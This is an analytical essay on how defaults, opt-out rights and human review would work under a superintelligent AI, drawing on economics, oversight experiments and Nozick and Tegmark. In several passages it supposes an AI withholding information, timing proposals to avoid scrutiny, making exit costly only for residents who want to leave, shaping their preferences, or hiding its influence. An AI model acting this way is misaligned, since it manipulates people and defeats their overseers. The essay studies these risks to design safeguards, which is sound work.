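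Baker, Gibbons and Murphy consider a boss who gives up a decision for good by selling the division. The courts would stop him from overruling the new owner. An AI could similarly hand control of the opt-out to an independent body, but the transfer would last only if somebody could stop the AI from taking it back.

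## Formal authority and real authority

If an independent body prevents the AI from ever removing the opt-out, and leaving a default takes one click, then a resident's right to choose her own medical plan is secure. The AI may still decide which plan she has, because it proposes one and she seldom knows enough to want another.

Economists have studied the same situation inside companies. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

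The better-informed party tends to hold real authority because a right to overrule is useful only to someone who knows of a better option. A boss who rejects a proposal without knowing the alternatives may end up with something worse, so she does better to approve it unless she thinks her subordinate's aims clash badly with her own.

An AI's deference to the resident is real if she can get another plan when she wants one, and she can do that with one click. But she has no real authority over her medical care if she never learns enough to want a different plan.

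### How much a person should check

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal (here the resident) has the right to decide, and an agent (here the AI) advises her. Several plans look alike until somebody investigates them, and at least one is so bad that she wouldn't pick a plan at random. The best plan for her is worth *B*. The AI's choice is worth a share α of that to her on average, so α measures how well the AI's aims match hers. With probability *e*, the AI knows enough to propose a plan.

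The resident decides how hard to investigate. With probability *E* she learns what every plan is worth and takes the best one. Otherwise she learns nothing and adopts the AI's proposal, if it has one. If neither of them knows anything, she gets nothing. Aghion and Tirole let the cost of investigating take any form that rises more and more steeply with *E*. A simple case is *kE*²/2, where *k* is larger the harder it is for her to compare plans. Her expected payoff is then

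*EB* + (1 − *E*)α*eB* − *kE*²/2.

If she investigates slightly harder, she is slightly more likely to get *B* instead of the α*eB* she can expect from relying on the AI. The gain is (1 − α*e*)*B* for each unit of *E*, and the extra cost is *kE*. Taking *e* as given, she should stop where the two are equal:

*E* = (1 − α*e*)*B*/*k*.

The table sets *B* and *k* to 1 and compares three advisers.

| Adviser | α | *e* | Chance that she finds the best plan herself | Chance that she adopts the proposal unchecked | Her expected payoff |
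|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 12.5% | 0.53 |
| Fairly good | 0.7 | 0.8 | 44% | 45% | 0.66 |
| Very good | 0.9 | 1 | 10% | 90% | 0.905 |

She can overrule any of the three AI advisers without penalty, but she accepts the very good adviser's choice without checking it 90% of the time. Its choice stands slightly more often than that overall, because when she does investigate, she may find that it had proposed the best plan.

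People therefore have less reason to check a better and more trustworthy adviser, and a right to refuse is of little use to someone who doesn't check. Making plans easier to compare would help, since halving *k* raises the chance that she finds out for herself from 10% to 20%. The effort of clicking does not appear in the formula, so making the opt-out even easier would not help.

In a company, *e* also depends on the principal, because subordinates search less when they expect a veto. Aghion and Tirole therefore argue that a boss may gain from being too busy to interfere. This is a weak reason for leaving a superintelligence alone, because it could evaluate every plan with little effort.

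### Overload, deadlines and missing information

A principal who oversees many decisions can give each one little attention. If the burden of investigating depends on her total effort, and she spreads that effort evenly over *m* equally important decisions, the formula becomes *E* = (1 − α*e*)*B*/(*km*). With the very good adviser and 300 defaults, the resident has one chance in 3,000 of finding the best option for any given default.

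Deadlines have a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal investigates less when a project will soon lose its value, and that she may approve it at once if she trusts the agent enough. An AI that chose when to present its proposals would therefore have some control over how closely people examined them. It might propose a risky change of treatment the evening before the hospital had to decide. Aghion and Tirole add that an agent may gain by proposing a project late if it suits the principal badly, although the delay could make her suspicious.

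An agent can also make checking easier by sharing what it knows, but it may have a reason not to. In the model, an agent who always knows the answer loses by helping the principal investigate, unless the principal's favourite project is as good for the agent as the agent's own. So if the AI had any stake of its own in which plan the user chose, it would gain by leaving the plans hard to compare, and it could do this without lying or changing the opt-out.

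The AI could also decide which plans the resident compares. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI in companies and argues that a system can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers keep the right to sign off. If the AI shows the resident three plans out of 40, she can study all three carefully and still miss the best one.

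However, the right to refuse can give an uninformed person some power. Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which one possible project would harm the principal, and the agent can prove that his proposal is a different one. She can then refuse to approve anything until he proves it. The resident could similarly reject every plan until the AI showed her that its choice would not leave her without cancer treatment. But this works only if she can verify the evidence. If she has to rely on the AI to tell her what the evidence means, threatening to refuse only gets her another assurance from the AI.

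### Whether following a good adviser is a loss

By the model's measure, the resident gains from a better adviser, getting 0.905 from the very good one and 0.53 from the mediocre one. If she kept investigating as hard as before, with *E* at 0.75, she would get only 0.69 from the very good adviser, because she would spend so much effort trying to improve a plan that was nearly right. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call uncritical acceptance of an AI's answers "cognitive surrender", but they agree that it is not inherently irrational to defer to a system that does better on average.

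Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, thinks losing autonomy is grave even if the AI's advice is excellent. He imagines an AI that is much smarter than people and acts in their best interests. People can then decide for themselves and do worse, or they can submit. He compares submitting to placing the whole human race under a guardian, and holds that no reward can make up for lost autonomy. His main support is the example of the "happy slave". American slave owners defended slavery by claiming their slaves were happy, and Krook replies that people deprived of their freedom cannot be truly happy.

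The comparison only partly fits the resident, because she can leave whenever she likes and a slave could not. People also let surgeons and pilots decide for them without losing autonomy in a way that troubles them. Krook's worry is more convincing when the AI also picks a person's job, partner and vote, because that leaves her few decisions through which to work out what she values. He also expects institutions to stop accepting human decisions once machines make better ones, which would take away the right to refuse as well as the habit of using it.

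Someone who cares only about results still has a reason to worry, because how much she checks depends on how good she thinks the AI is. Suppose she thinks α is 0.9, but the AI has changed and α is now 0.3. She goes on checking 10% of the time and gets about 0.37. If she had known, she would have raised *E* to 0.7 and got about 0.55. She can use the model to decide how hard to look for a better plan only if she knows how far to trust the AI, and she may need to check some of its choices to learn that.

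Years of deference could also make checking harder. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) predicts an "accuracy paradox", in which an assistant that is always right teaches people less about judging for themselves than one they know makes mistakes, because people learn by checking and a perfect record gives them no reason to check. If the resident's lack of practice had doubled *k*, she could get only about 0.42 even after discovering that α had fallen to 0.3. So deferring to a good adviser can be the right policy each day and still leave her poorly prepared if the adviser gets worse.

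### Experiments in which people could reject AI advice

Researchers have tested how people use this freedom by giving them AI advice that is sometimes wrong. The table's rates for following wrong advice are 100% minus the share of wrong advice that people rejected.

| Experiment | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles in a laboratory (Shaw and Nave) | 92.7% | 79.8% |
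| Puzzles online, no reward or feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Puzzles online, with rewards and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 92.2% | 57.7% |
| Car prices, overall verdict only (Mishra and colleagues) | 69.8% | 58.1% |
| Car prices, separate verdicts also shown (Mishra and colleagues) | 74.7% | 64.2% |

Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Two thirds of them could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, and were free to ignore it. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong one to the others. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and the rates in the table cover only those puzzles.

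The 79.8% probably overstates how much the chatbot misled people, because many would have given the tempting answer without help. Accuracy is a better measure. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when its advice was right but only 31.5% when its advice was wrong. They were also more confident than people working alone, although about half the advice was wrong.

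People who trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often. In a further experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some of them for each correct answer and immediately told them whether they were right. This raised the share of wrong advice they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%, though they still accepted more than half of it. They also followed right advice slightly more often. One explanation, based on the model, is that the payment gave them more to gain by checking, and the feedback showed them that the chatbot was less reliable than they had thought. The experiment combined payment and feedback, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

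People followed 72.3% of the wrong advice with a 30-second limit on each puzzle and 74.6% without it, which doesn't support Aghion and Tirole's prediction that urgency makes people approve more. Most participants may already have been checking so little that the limit could hardly reduce it further.

Showing people more of the AI's reasoning is an obvious remedy, but it may not help them reject the AI's mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. As the table shows, the second group followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong.

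The effect came from cases in which the two separate verdicts agreed, where showing both cut the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. Yet agreement was no evidence that the AI was right, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing the conflict made no difference. Written explanations led people to follow right advice more often but did not measurably help them reject wrong advice.

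The resident could have the same problem. An account of how the AI chose her plan explains its reasoning, but she also needs to know about the plan itself. Better displays may not be enough either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new way of showing people what an AI agent had done. Participants found the agent's errors faster and felt more confident, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate.

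*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports the most extreme results. Its five experiments asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform. The experiments used an AI model that nearly always got these questions wrong, and people could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people who could consult the AI declined 6% of the time, compared with 36% for those without it.

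Across the conditions with no money at stake, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Some people must have answered incorrectly when they would have been right without it. Confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it.

Marcoccia and colleagues then paid people 10 cents for each right answer and charged them 10 cents for each wrong one. When a reminder of the stakes appeared with every question, people with the AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. Without the AI, people facing the same stakes declined 41% of the time. In another experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, much as a default does, and hardly anyone declined when no money was at stake.

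These experiments show that people can greatly overrate an AI, but not how they would treat one that deserved their trust. The researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong, and the participants had no way to know this. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that following AI advice is usually rational, and they did not test whether mostly correct advice reduces "I don't know" answers by as much.

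Expertise helps somewhat. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when an AI labelled teaching examples wrongly, tutors also got 66% of them wrong, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online. Wrong AI advice also does not always do harm. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI had little confidence. Seeing the AI's leading answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong.

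Judges seem more willing to disagree with algorithms than the people in these experiments. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites several studies in which people often overrode the algorithms' recommendations. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, perhaps because they made good use of information it lacked. People who have their own information about a case can therefore keep real authority over it. This advantage would shrink if a superintelligence already had the resident's records and could interpret them better than her doctor.

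### Human review of automated decisions

If residents cannot check the AI's choices themselves, somebody else could check them on their behalf. European law relies on this idea. Article 22 of the GDPR provides for human intervention in certain automated decisions, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that simply adding a person does not ensure better outcomes.

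Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested human oversight of AI recommendations for the European Commission. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to. Some received recommendations from an AI that favoured men and Germans, and others from an AI designed to be fair. The professionals were as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

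According to an earlier account of the project by the EU Policy Lab (2024), however, the participants largely ignored the AI's advice. They kept much of the real authority but used it according to their own biases as well as the AI's. In interviews, they generally put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. A human reviewer who controls the decision can therefore still fail the person it affects.

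Better AI also makes a reviewer's job harder. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors, so checking very accurate work can cost more than checking poor work. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon find that keeping reviewers motivated also costs more as AI improves. Suppose checking a case takes £1 worth of effort, and a reviewer earns a bonus for each mistake she catches. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus must be at least £10 if the AI errs in one case in ten, and at least £1,000 if it errs in one case in a thousand.

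Recruiters relaxed in this way in an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* reports that recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each CV and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with a worse one stayed alert and improved with practice. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* concludes that an employer who wants the best result from recruiter and AI together may have to weigh the quality of the AI against the effort it discourages. This would be an odd trade-off for a medical plan, since residents would have to accept worse recommendations to keep their reviewers attentive.

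It is also hard to tell from outside whether a review is real. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that a declaration of human oversight proves nothing, and that auditors should look at how often reviewers reject the AI's output, why they do so and how long they take. It adds that frequent corrections don't prove good oversight either. Suppose an AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer rejects right and wrong advice at the rates found in Shaw and Nave's laboratory. She rejects about 69 of the right recommendations and 10 of the wrong ones. That is about 79 rejections for 50 mistakes, but 40 of the mistakes still get through.

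A low rejection rate is just as hard to interpret. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority partly by how often a boss overrules her subordinates, but warn that subordinates may not propose what they expect her to refuse. An AI that could predict a reviewer's objections might never propose anything she would reject. Her rejection rate would then be zero even if she had a great deal of influence, just as it would be if she approved everything without reading it.

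Auditors could tell these cases apart by giving reviewers some recommendations that the auditors know to be wrong, a method that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for training. The paper also says that overriding the AI should not hurt a reviewer's career, but it does if the employer judges reviewers by how many cases they finish. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) says that approval is substantive only if a person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation.

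A reviewer of the resident's medical plan would also need evidence that did not come from the AI. If she read only the AI's summary, she could notice that its argument was inconsistent, but not that it had left out a symptom. A doctor who had examined the resident could notice the omission, provided she had enough time and the AI did not decide whether she kept her job.

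## How low exit costs must be under a superintelligence

A resident who has good information and her own doctor to check the AI's work may still want a different medical plan. Whether leaving is too hard for her depends on the standard we use. Libertarian paternalists want leaving to be trivially easy, lawyers compare how hard it is to leave with how hard it is to join, and in the model of procrastination a person weighs the trouble of leaving today against the loss from waiting until tomorrow. These standards work fairly well for phone settings and subscriptions, but less well for a superintelligence, which could set a great many defaults, know each resident intimately and control the process for leaving.

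### Seven thresholds

For each threshold, the table gives one case where it leads to the right verdict and one where it leads to the wrong one. An exit "passes" if it meets the threshold in that row.

| Threshold | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial in absolute terms | A two-hour form to change a grocery delivery day fails | 1,000 two-minute refusals pass, because each one is trivial |
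| No harder than joining or returning | A plan that takes two hours to leave and one click to rejoin fails | A community with a one-click entrance and exit passes, although a member of 20 years would lose her friends by leaving |
| Small relative to the stakes | A ten-minute identity check passes for a change of surgeon but fails for a change of delivery day | A £1,000 fee to escape a £100,000 loss passes, even for someone who doesn't have £1,000 |
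| Small against one day's delay | A £10 form that would bring £1 a day fails, because people put it off | A 10p click that would bring £1 a day passes, even if the resident has no idea she is losing anything |
| Low for the worst-placed person | A form that only healthy people can finish fails | Every default fails for an unconscious patient, who cannot refuse at any cost |
| Free of later penalty | One click followed by longer waits for care fails | One click passes even if the AI then ignores the resident's interests, provided it treats everyone outside its system that way |
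| Not adjustable at the AI's will | A one-click exit that the AI could remove tonight fails | A two-hour form that only a court can change passes |

The stakes and delay thresholds are closely related. A person who counts later benefits at 70% of their value acts today only if the trouble of opting out is worth less than about 2.33 days of the gain. That is 0.64% of the total if the gain lasts a year and 0.06% if it lasts ten. A designer who thought trouble worth 5% of a year's gain was reasonable would allow almost eight times this person's limit.

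The delay threshold can also be too strict. If a default costs her 1p a day, she will put off even a 10p click, but she loses only £3.65 a year. It seems fussy to call that a loss of freedom, although hundreds of such losses would add up.

An AI that can predict who wants to leave could also keep the average exit cost below a limit while defeating the limit's purpose. Suppose 100 residents are in a plan, and ten of them would gain £1 a day by leaving. The AI lets the 90 contented residents leave with a click that costs them 10p, but makes the other ten fill in a form that costs them £3. The average exit cost is 39p, well below the £2.33 limit, yet all ten put off the form and stay. Inspectors therefore need to check the exit cost for the worst-placed person who wants to leave. They also need to check that somebody else can refuse for an unconscious patient.

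A ban on adjusting the exit would stop the AI from improving it. A better rule would let the AI make leaving easier at any time, but require someone else's permission before making it harder.

### A thousand small refusals

Suppose the AI sets 1,000 defaults for a resident, from her medical plan to the temperature of her bedroom, and she can refuse each in two minutes. Refusing all of them would take a little over 33 hours, not counting the time she would need to consider the alternatives.

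Few people would want to refuse everything. Suppose a superintelligence sets 1,000 defaults for someone, and only 50 don't suit her. Refusing those 50 takes 100 minutes at two minutes each, but reading the whole list to find them takes over four hours, even at 15 seconds per default. Koralus (2025) points out in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that even an employee with a single default pension must spend time considering the form to get her full choice back. People with many defaults must also spend that time on the ones that suit them.

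Users can review a system's defaults only if they are told what those defaults are. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports an audit of about 30 AI products, in which only 40% of the privacy settings and actions came with any statement of what happens if the user does nothing. For opt-outs that users must request from the company, the figure was 19%.

New defaults may also arrive faster than people can refuse them. Beignon and colleagues found that the note-taking app Notion put an AI summary field in each new database, so users who didn't want one had to delete it every time. If a superintelligence introduced 20 defaults a day and each took two minutes to refuse, someone who refused them all would spend 40 minutes a day doing it.

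It makes sense to limit the total time a resident needs to refuse the AI's defaults, as well as the time for each refusal. If she should be able to refuse 1,000 defaults within an hour, each refusal can take at most 3.6 seconds on average. The AI could meet the one-hour limit by making each refusal faster, setting fewer defaults, or letting her refuse many at once.

### One general refusal

Colorado's privacy regulations recognise the universal opt-out mechanism, a tool that refuses certain uses of a person's data on her behalf. She turns it on once instead of writing to each company. This works partly because she wants the same thing from all of them, which is to leave her data alone.

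A general refusal of an AI's defaults is harder to design, because something has to replace them. The AI could ask her about each matter as it came up, but that would bring back the 33 hours. It could arrange nothing, which might suit a healthy adult looking for a job but not someone who needs an ambulance. Or it could give everyone who refuses the same standard arrangement, which would still be a default, but not one the AI had fitted to her.

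Koralus argues that arranging nothing for a resident is not just another way of steering her, because any government that isn't totalitarian must distinguish between acting and leaving people alone. On that view, she can reasonably ask the AI to stay out of the parts of her life that she can manage herself. She could choose a fallback for each of ten areas, such as work, housing and medicine, in about 20 minutes.

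All of this concerns what the AI arranges for her. She may also object to what it knows about her. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed an AI that observes everyone closely enough to predict how much they would value any possible outcome. It then acts on everyone's values, with equal weight for each person and an adjustment in favour of the least satisfied. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls this design "collectivist and intrusive" and admits that it clashes with his own somewhat libertarian instincts. To soften it, he suggests two levels of opting out:

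- At level 1, a person has no dealings with the AI agent that would otherwise talk with her. The main system still observes her and counts her values, though perhaps less accurately.
- At level 2, the system also stops modelling her values and observes her only incidentally, for instance when she talks to someone it is watching.

Level 1 does little for a person who objects to being watched. Level 2 meets that objection but leaves her with no direct influence on what the AI does. Hibbard says her only protection would be the compassion of other people, whose values the AI still counts.

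Suppose the AI must build a noisy depot either beside her house, where she would lose 20 units of wellbeing, or beside ten other people, where each of them would lose 1 unit. If the AI counts everybody equally, it builds beside the ten. If she has chosen level 2, it counts no loss at her house and builds there. Her neighbours' compassion could protect her. If 1,000 people each minded her losses a thousandth as much as their own, the AI would again count a loss of 20 units at her house and build beside the ten. But a hermit or an unpopular person might not have enough people who cared.

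The AI has not penalised her in the ordinary sense, because it would also ignore anyone else it didn't model. Yet few people would call level 2 a reasonable exit if it meant they could be ignored like this. She also cannot escape the AI's effects at either level, since the depot is just as loud whether or not she deals with the AI that placed it.

A minimum standard that applied to everyone, whether or not the AI modelled them, would help. For example, a limit on noise outside any home would protect a resident even if the AI knew nothing about her feelings. Hibbard considers such rules for protecting people from AIs that serve others. He warns that ethical rules can be ambiguous, and that objective measures of health would have to change as people changed. Despite these difficulties, a noise limit that needs revising every few years would protect her better than hoping that enough neighbours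 care.

### When the default gap misleads

Once the AI fitted its defaults to individuals, auditors would have trouble using the default gap to check whether people are free to leave.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 residents prefer plan A and 400 prefer plan B, and the AI gives each of them the plan they prefer as their default, so nobody switches. Everyone whose default is A has A, and nobody whose default is B has it, so the gap between the two groups is 100 percentage points, the largest possible. The defaults haven't kept anyone in a plan they didn't want, but the figures would be the same if the AI had made switching impossible.

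An auditor could separate the two cases by assigning some residents to plans at random, then comparing how many end up in plan A among those who started there and those who didn't. If residents know what they want and can leave easily, 60% of both groups will end up in plan A, and the gap will be zero. If they can't leave, the gap will be 100 percentage points. The trial would start about half its participants in a plan that doesn't suit them. It would also be hard to hide from the AI, which would detect which residents were not in the plan it had picked and could make leaving easier for them alone.

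Well-fitted defaults also make a broken exit harder to notice. If only one resident in 10,000 ever leaves, the exit could be broken for months before anyone found out, so someone should test it regularly.

Randomly assigning people to default plans does not reveal the AI's influence if the AI can change what people want. Suppose it persuades 90% of residents to prefer plan A. They will choose A whether they start in A or B, so the two groups will choose A at the same rate, just as they would if everyone had chosen freely.

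*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) tested a mild form of such influence. An AI gave people recommendations and, for some of them, tailored its arguments to their circumstances without changing the recommendation or the evidence. Tailoring raised the share of cases in which people reconsidered from 35.0% to 59.2%, but made no detectable difference to how they rated the AI on any of seven measures, including trust and likeability. This suggests that an AI could change many decisions without making people more suspicious of it, so a survey of residents' trust might not reveal this influence. The result doesn't prove that anyone was manipulated, since good advisers also relate their arguments to the person in front of them.

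*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) uses the term "manipulation externality" for cases in which one party changes the process that forms another's preferences, and nothing in the economy prices, compensates or governs the change. Economists can value a harm such as factory smoke by asking what people would pay to be rid of it, but this method fails for a change in preferences because the answer depends on the preferences that have changed. Perrier treats a change as harmless if it comes from the person's own learning or from public information. That distinction is useful, but an AI could satisfy it and still determine what a resident wanted by choosing which public information reached her.

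The philosopher Robert Nozick met the same problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines that anyone can create a world and fill it with people, who may leave for any world they can imagine. The right to leave would not protect these people from exploitation if their creator made them want nothing more than to live in his world, even as "abject slaves", because they would never go. Nozick therefore forbids the creator to design people or their histories in ways that he knows will cause them to want this. The ban covers only what the creator knows because, Nozick argues, he cannot exploit what he does not know about.

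That limit leaves human parents and planners a lot of freedom, because they can rarely foresee what a child will want. A superintelligence might foresee it for every school it could offer. Read literally, the ban would then rule out any school that made children happy with the AI's rule, including one that just taught them well. A more workable rule would forbid the AI from choosing a school on the grounds that its pupils grow up unwilling to leave. Enforcing that rule would require finding out why the AI chose the school, which is much harder than counting how many people leave.

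*Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, describes a still more awkward case, in which a superintelligence acts as a "protector god". It makes people happier only in ways that preserve their feeling of being in control, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. They can't refuse its influence because they don't know about it, and if surveyed, they would say they were confident of their freedom.

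### A personal AI that refuses

A resident might leave all this to a personal AI that studied the 1,000 defaults, refused the ones she would dislike and ignored attempts to persuade her to accept them. This would save her the 33 hours of refusals, but she would now depend on the personal AI's own defaults, which determine what it refuses when she has given no instructions.

A refusal sent by default on someone's behalf may not be her own. Website owners can already tell AI companies not to train on their pages, and the firms that host or protect the sites sometimes send this signal by default. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) attributes between 15% and 78% of these opt-outs to vendor defaults. The law has not settled whether these count as the owners' decisions. Leaving everything to the owners would respect their autonomy, but most of them never make a choice.

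Under Colorado's privacy regulations, as quoted in *Remarks on the Relevance of Privacy Expectations for Default Opt-out Settings* (2026), a tool that comes pre-installed with a device may not have the universal opt-out switched on by default. But if a consumer adopts a separate tool marketed as a way to opt out, the opt-out counts as her own free and unambiguous choice. By the same reasoning, a personal AI's refusals would count as a person's own if she had chosen the AI to refuse for her, but not if the superintelligence had issued one to everybody.

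One choice of this kind can't settle all 1,000 questions, though. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* proposes a stricter rule, that AI agents may not express preferences on the user's behalf. If she isn't there to decide, the agent must refer the matter to her or decline the task. This keeps her in charge, but she would have to answer many questions. Products are already moving toward asking users fewer questions. According to the same audit, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, now starts interactive sessions in a mode where an automatic classifier, not the user, approves its actions.

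A personal AI that refuses defaults on a resident's behalf might misjudge what she wants. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) found that people's choices became less distinctive and less diverse when AI agents made them. Personalising the agents helped, and in one study the personalised agents picked more unusual options than the participants had. But most personalised agents did little to preserve the differences between people, such as who had the more unusual tastes. Later agents may well do better, but a resident with unusual tastes would still have reason to check some of her agent's refusals, because the agent could steer her towards typical choices as easily as the defaults did.

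Koralus instead wants personal AIs to ask good questions and help their users reach their own judgements, because he fears that AI trained to steer people will give them "autocomplete for life". This deals with the loss of judgement better than an agent that silently refuses things, but it takes time. Even a five-minute conversation about each of 1,000 defaults would take 83 hours, so she would have to save such conversations for the decisions she cares about most.

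The personal AI must also be able to judge what the superintelligence tells it. If it is much weaker, the superintelligence can mislead it as easily as it could mislead the resident. If it is about as strong, it may be dangerous to other people. Hibbard expects private AIs to watch everyone, because knowing more about other people helps them serve their owners. He thinks competition between these AIs could end very badly for at least some humans. The AIs might avoid this by agreeing on a common set of goals, but then a resident who switched personal AIs might get much the same defaults, since both AIs would be carrying out the same agreement.

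Personal AIs move the problem without always making it worse. A resident who can choose among several independently made agents and dismiss one that serves her badly has more control than one who faces a single system alone. She would have much less control if the superintelligence supplied all the agents.

### Arrangements that nobody can leave alone

A superintelligence cannot let individuals opt out of everything it provides. If it keeps the peace by stopping people from building weapons, a resident who exempted herself would take away her neighbours' protection. If she drove outside its traffic system, she would put other drivers at risk. For such shared arrangements, the closest thing to an opt-out may be moving somewhere with different rules.

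Nozick builds his account of utopia on this kind of exit. People differ too much for one community to suit them all, so he proposes a framework of many communities that people may enter if admitted and leave if they wish. A community may be communist or strictly religious as long as nobody has to stay in it. He uses the term "east-berlin" for a world that some inhabitants may not leave.

In Nozick's ideal version, the right to leave lets unhappy people escape and also makes communities compete for members, so each person can get roughly what she contributes. A tyrant would lose everyone he exploited. But no community would admit a person who took more from it than she gave. This is a serious problem under a superintelligence that does nearly all the useful work, because a newcomer would have little to offer. Nozick adds that people can also gain from each other's company without making anyone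 worse off, which helps somewhat. Communities might then compete for people who were pleasant to live with, but a difficult person could have a full right to leave and still find no community that would admit her.

He also lists ways the real world falls short of the ideal. There may not be enough like-minded people to start the community someone wants. Finding out about other communities and moving to them costs something, and some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

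Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" scenario removes most of these obstacles. A superintelligence has ended poverty and disease and divided the Earth into sectors devoted to interests such as knowledge, art, pleasure, wilderness or a particular religion. People are "initially free to move between sectors whenever they want", and hypersonic transport makes the journey short. The AI teaches every child that other sectors exist and that they may move there, which addresses Nozick's worry about ignorance more fully than most real societies do.

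But people can only move between sectors, and the AI rules all of them. It enforces universal rules, including bans on harming others, making weapons and building a rival superintelligence. Everyone wears a device that can watch, punish, sedate or kill them. A personal AI strong enough to limit the ruling AI's power would presumably break the ban on rivals.

Local rules also cause problems. If two women fall in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison, the AI lets them choose between prison and leaving forever. If they leave, they can't see their old friends again unless those friends leave too. Tegmark summarizes the scenario by saying that anyone who suffers does so by "their own free choice". That is hard to accept in this couple's case, because although they can leave in an hour, they never chose the rule, and the AI enforces both penalties.

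Nozick saw that leaving is harder for people who have put down roots. He writes that "If you don't like it here, don't join" has more force than telling people to leave. A community may also become quite different from the one its members joined. He proposes a contract under which the community compensates members if it departs from an agreed structure, and they can use the money to leave. An AI could do something similar by paying for a new home whenever it changed a sector's rules. The contract would not help someone born there who never signed one, and no payment would replace the friends she would lose by leaving.

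A resident might prefer an exemption to a new home. Nozick holds that a small commune may refuse to exempt a member from sharing its wealth, because the others would have to live face to face with her refusal. That reason doesn't apply to a nation, where he thinks people have a right to opt out of some requirements and the other citizens should bear the burden of designing the rules to allow it. An AI that governs millions of strangers is much more like a nation than a commune. It could also easily tailor rules to individuals, so an exemption would seldom be too much trouble. Perhaps it could let a resident take off a tracking device if it kept a close watch on dangerous materials instead.

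Exit to another community also protects people only if life there is good enough. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) shows this in a model where people meet in pairs, each represented by an AI they have chosen, which either cooperates or may exploit a cooperative partner. People can refuse a match and take a fallback payoff instead. If the fallback is worse than being exploited, nobody refuses, so the right to refuse changes nothing. If the fallback is better than being exploited but worse than cooperating, everyone may settle on cooperative AIs and turn exploiters away, though the model also has equilibria in which cooperative preferences decline. A superintelligence that controlled the worst place people could flee to would therefore control how much bad treatment they tolerated elsewhere.

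Nozick's framework needs somebody to guarantee people's right to leave, and they cannot leave that guarantor. Chandran Kukathas, who defends formal exit rights, objects to Nozick on related grounds. According to *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, he argues that the utopia Nozick wants "is achievable outside the state but not within it". The part people cannot leave might be small, as with Tegmark's "gatekeeper", a superintelligence whose only aim is to prevent another one and which interferes as little as it can. People could organise everything else as they liked, but the gatekeeper wouldn't stop them from causing terrible suffering or even dying out.

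### Would a good enough ruler make exit unimportant?

People want a way out mainly because rulers are often selfish or wrong. If a superintelligence were neither, a resident might have no use for one.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the future of humanity, supports part of this view. It argues that a superintelligence could rule without coercing people, because avoiding coercion can be one of its aims. People's decisions could remain their own in a world it had arranged, just as physics doesn't coerce people even though they obey its laws in every detail. The argument assumes that the AI cares at least slightly about humanity, and one commenter replies that people could die out if it cared even a little less. The essay also accepts that humanity would probably get only a tiny share of the universe's resources, which would limit how far people could ever develop, even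 if they could change medical plans or sectors.

The comparison with physics fails because a ruler, unlike gravity, can respond to people who displease it. A ruler that leaves people's decisions alone could stop tomorrow, and people who knew this would behave accordingly. Some people in Tegmark's scenario wish humans had more say in their own future, but they keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal. The AI would receive few complaints from them, however many were unhappy.

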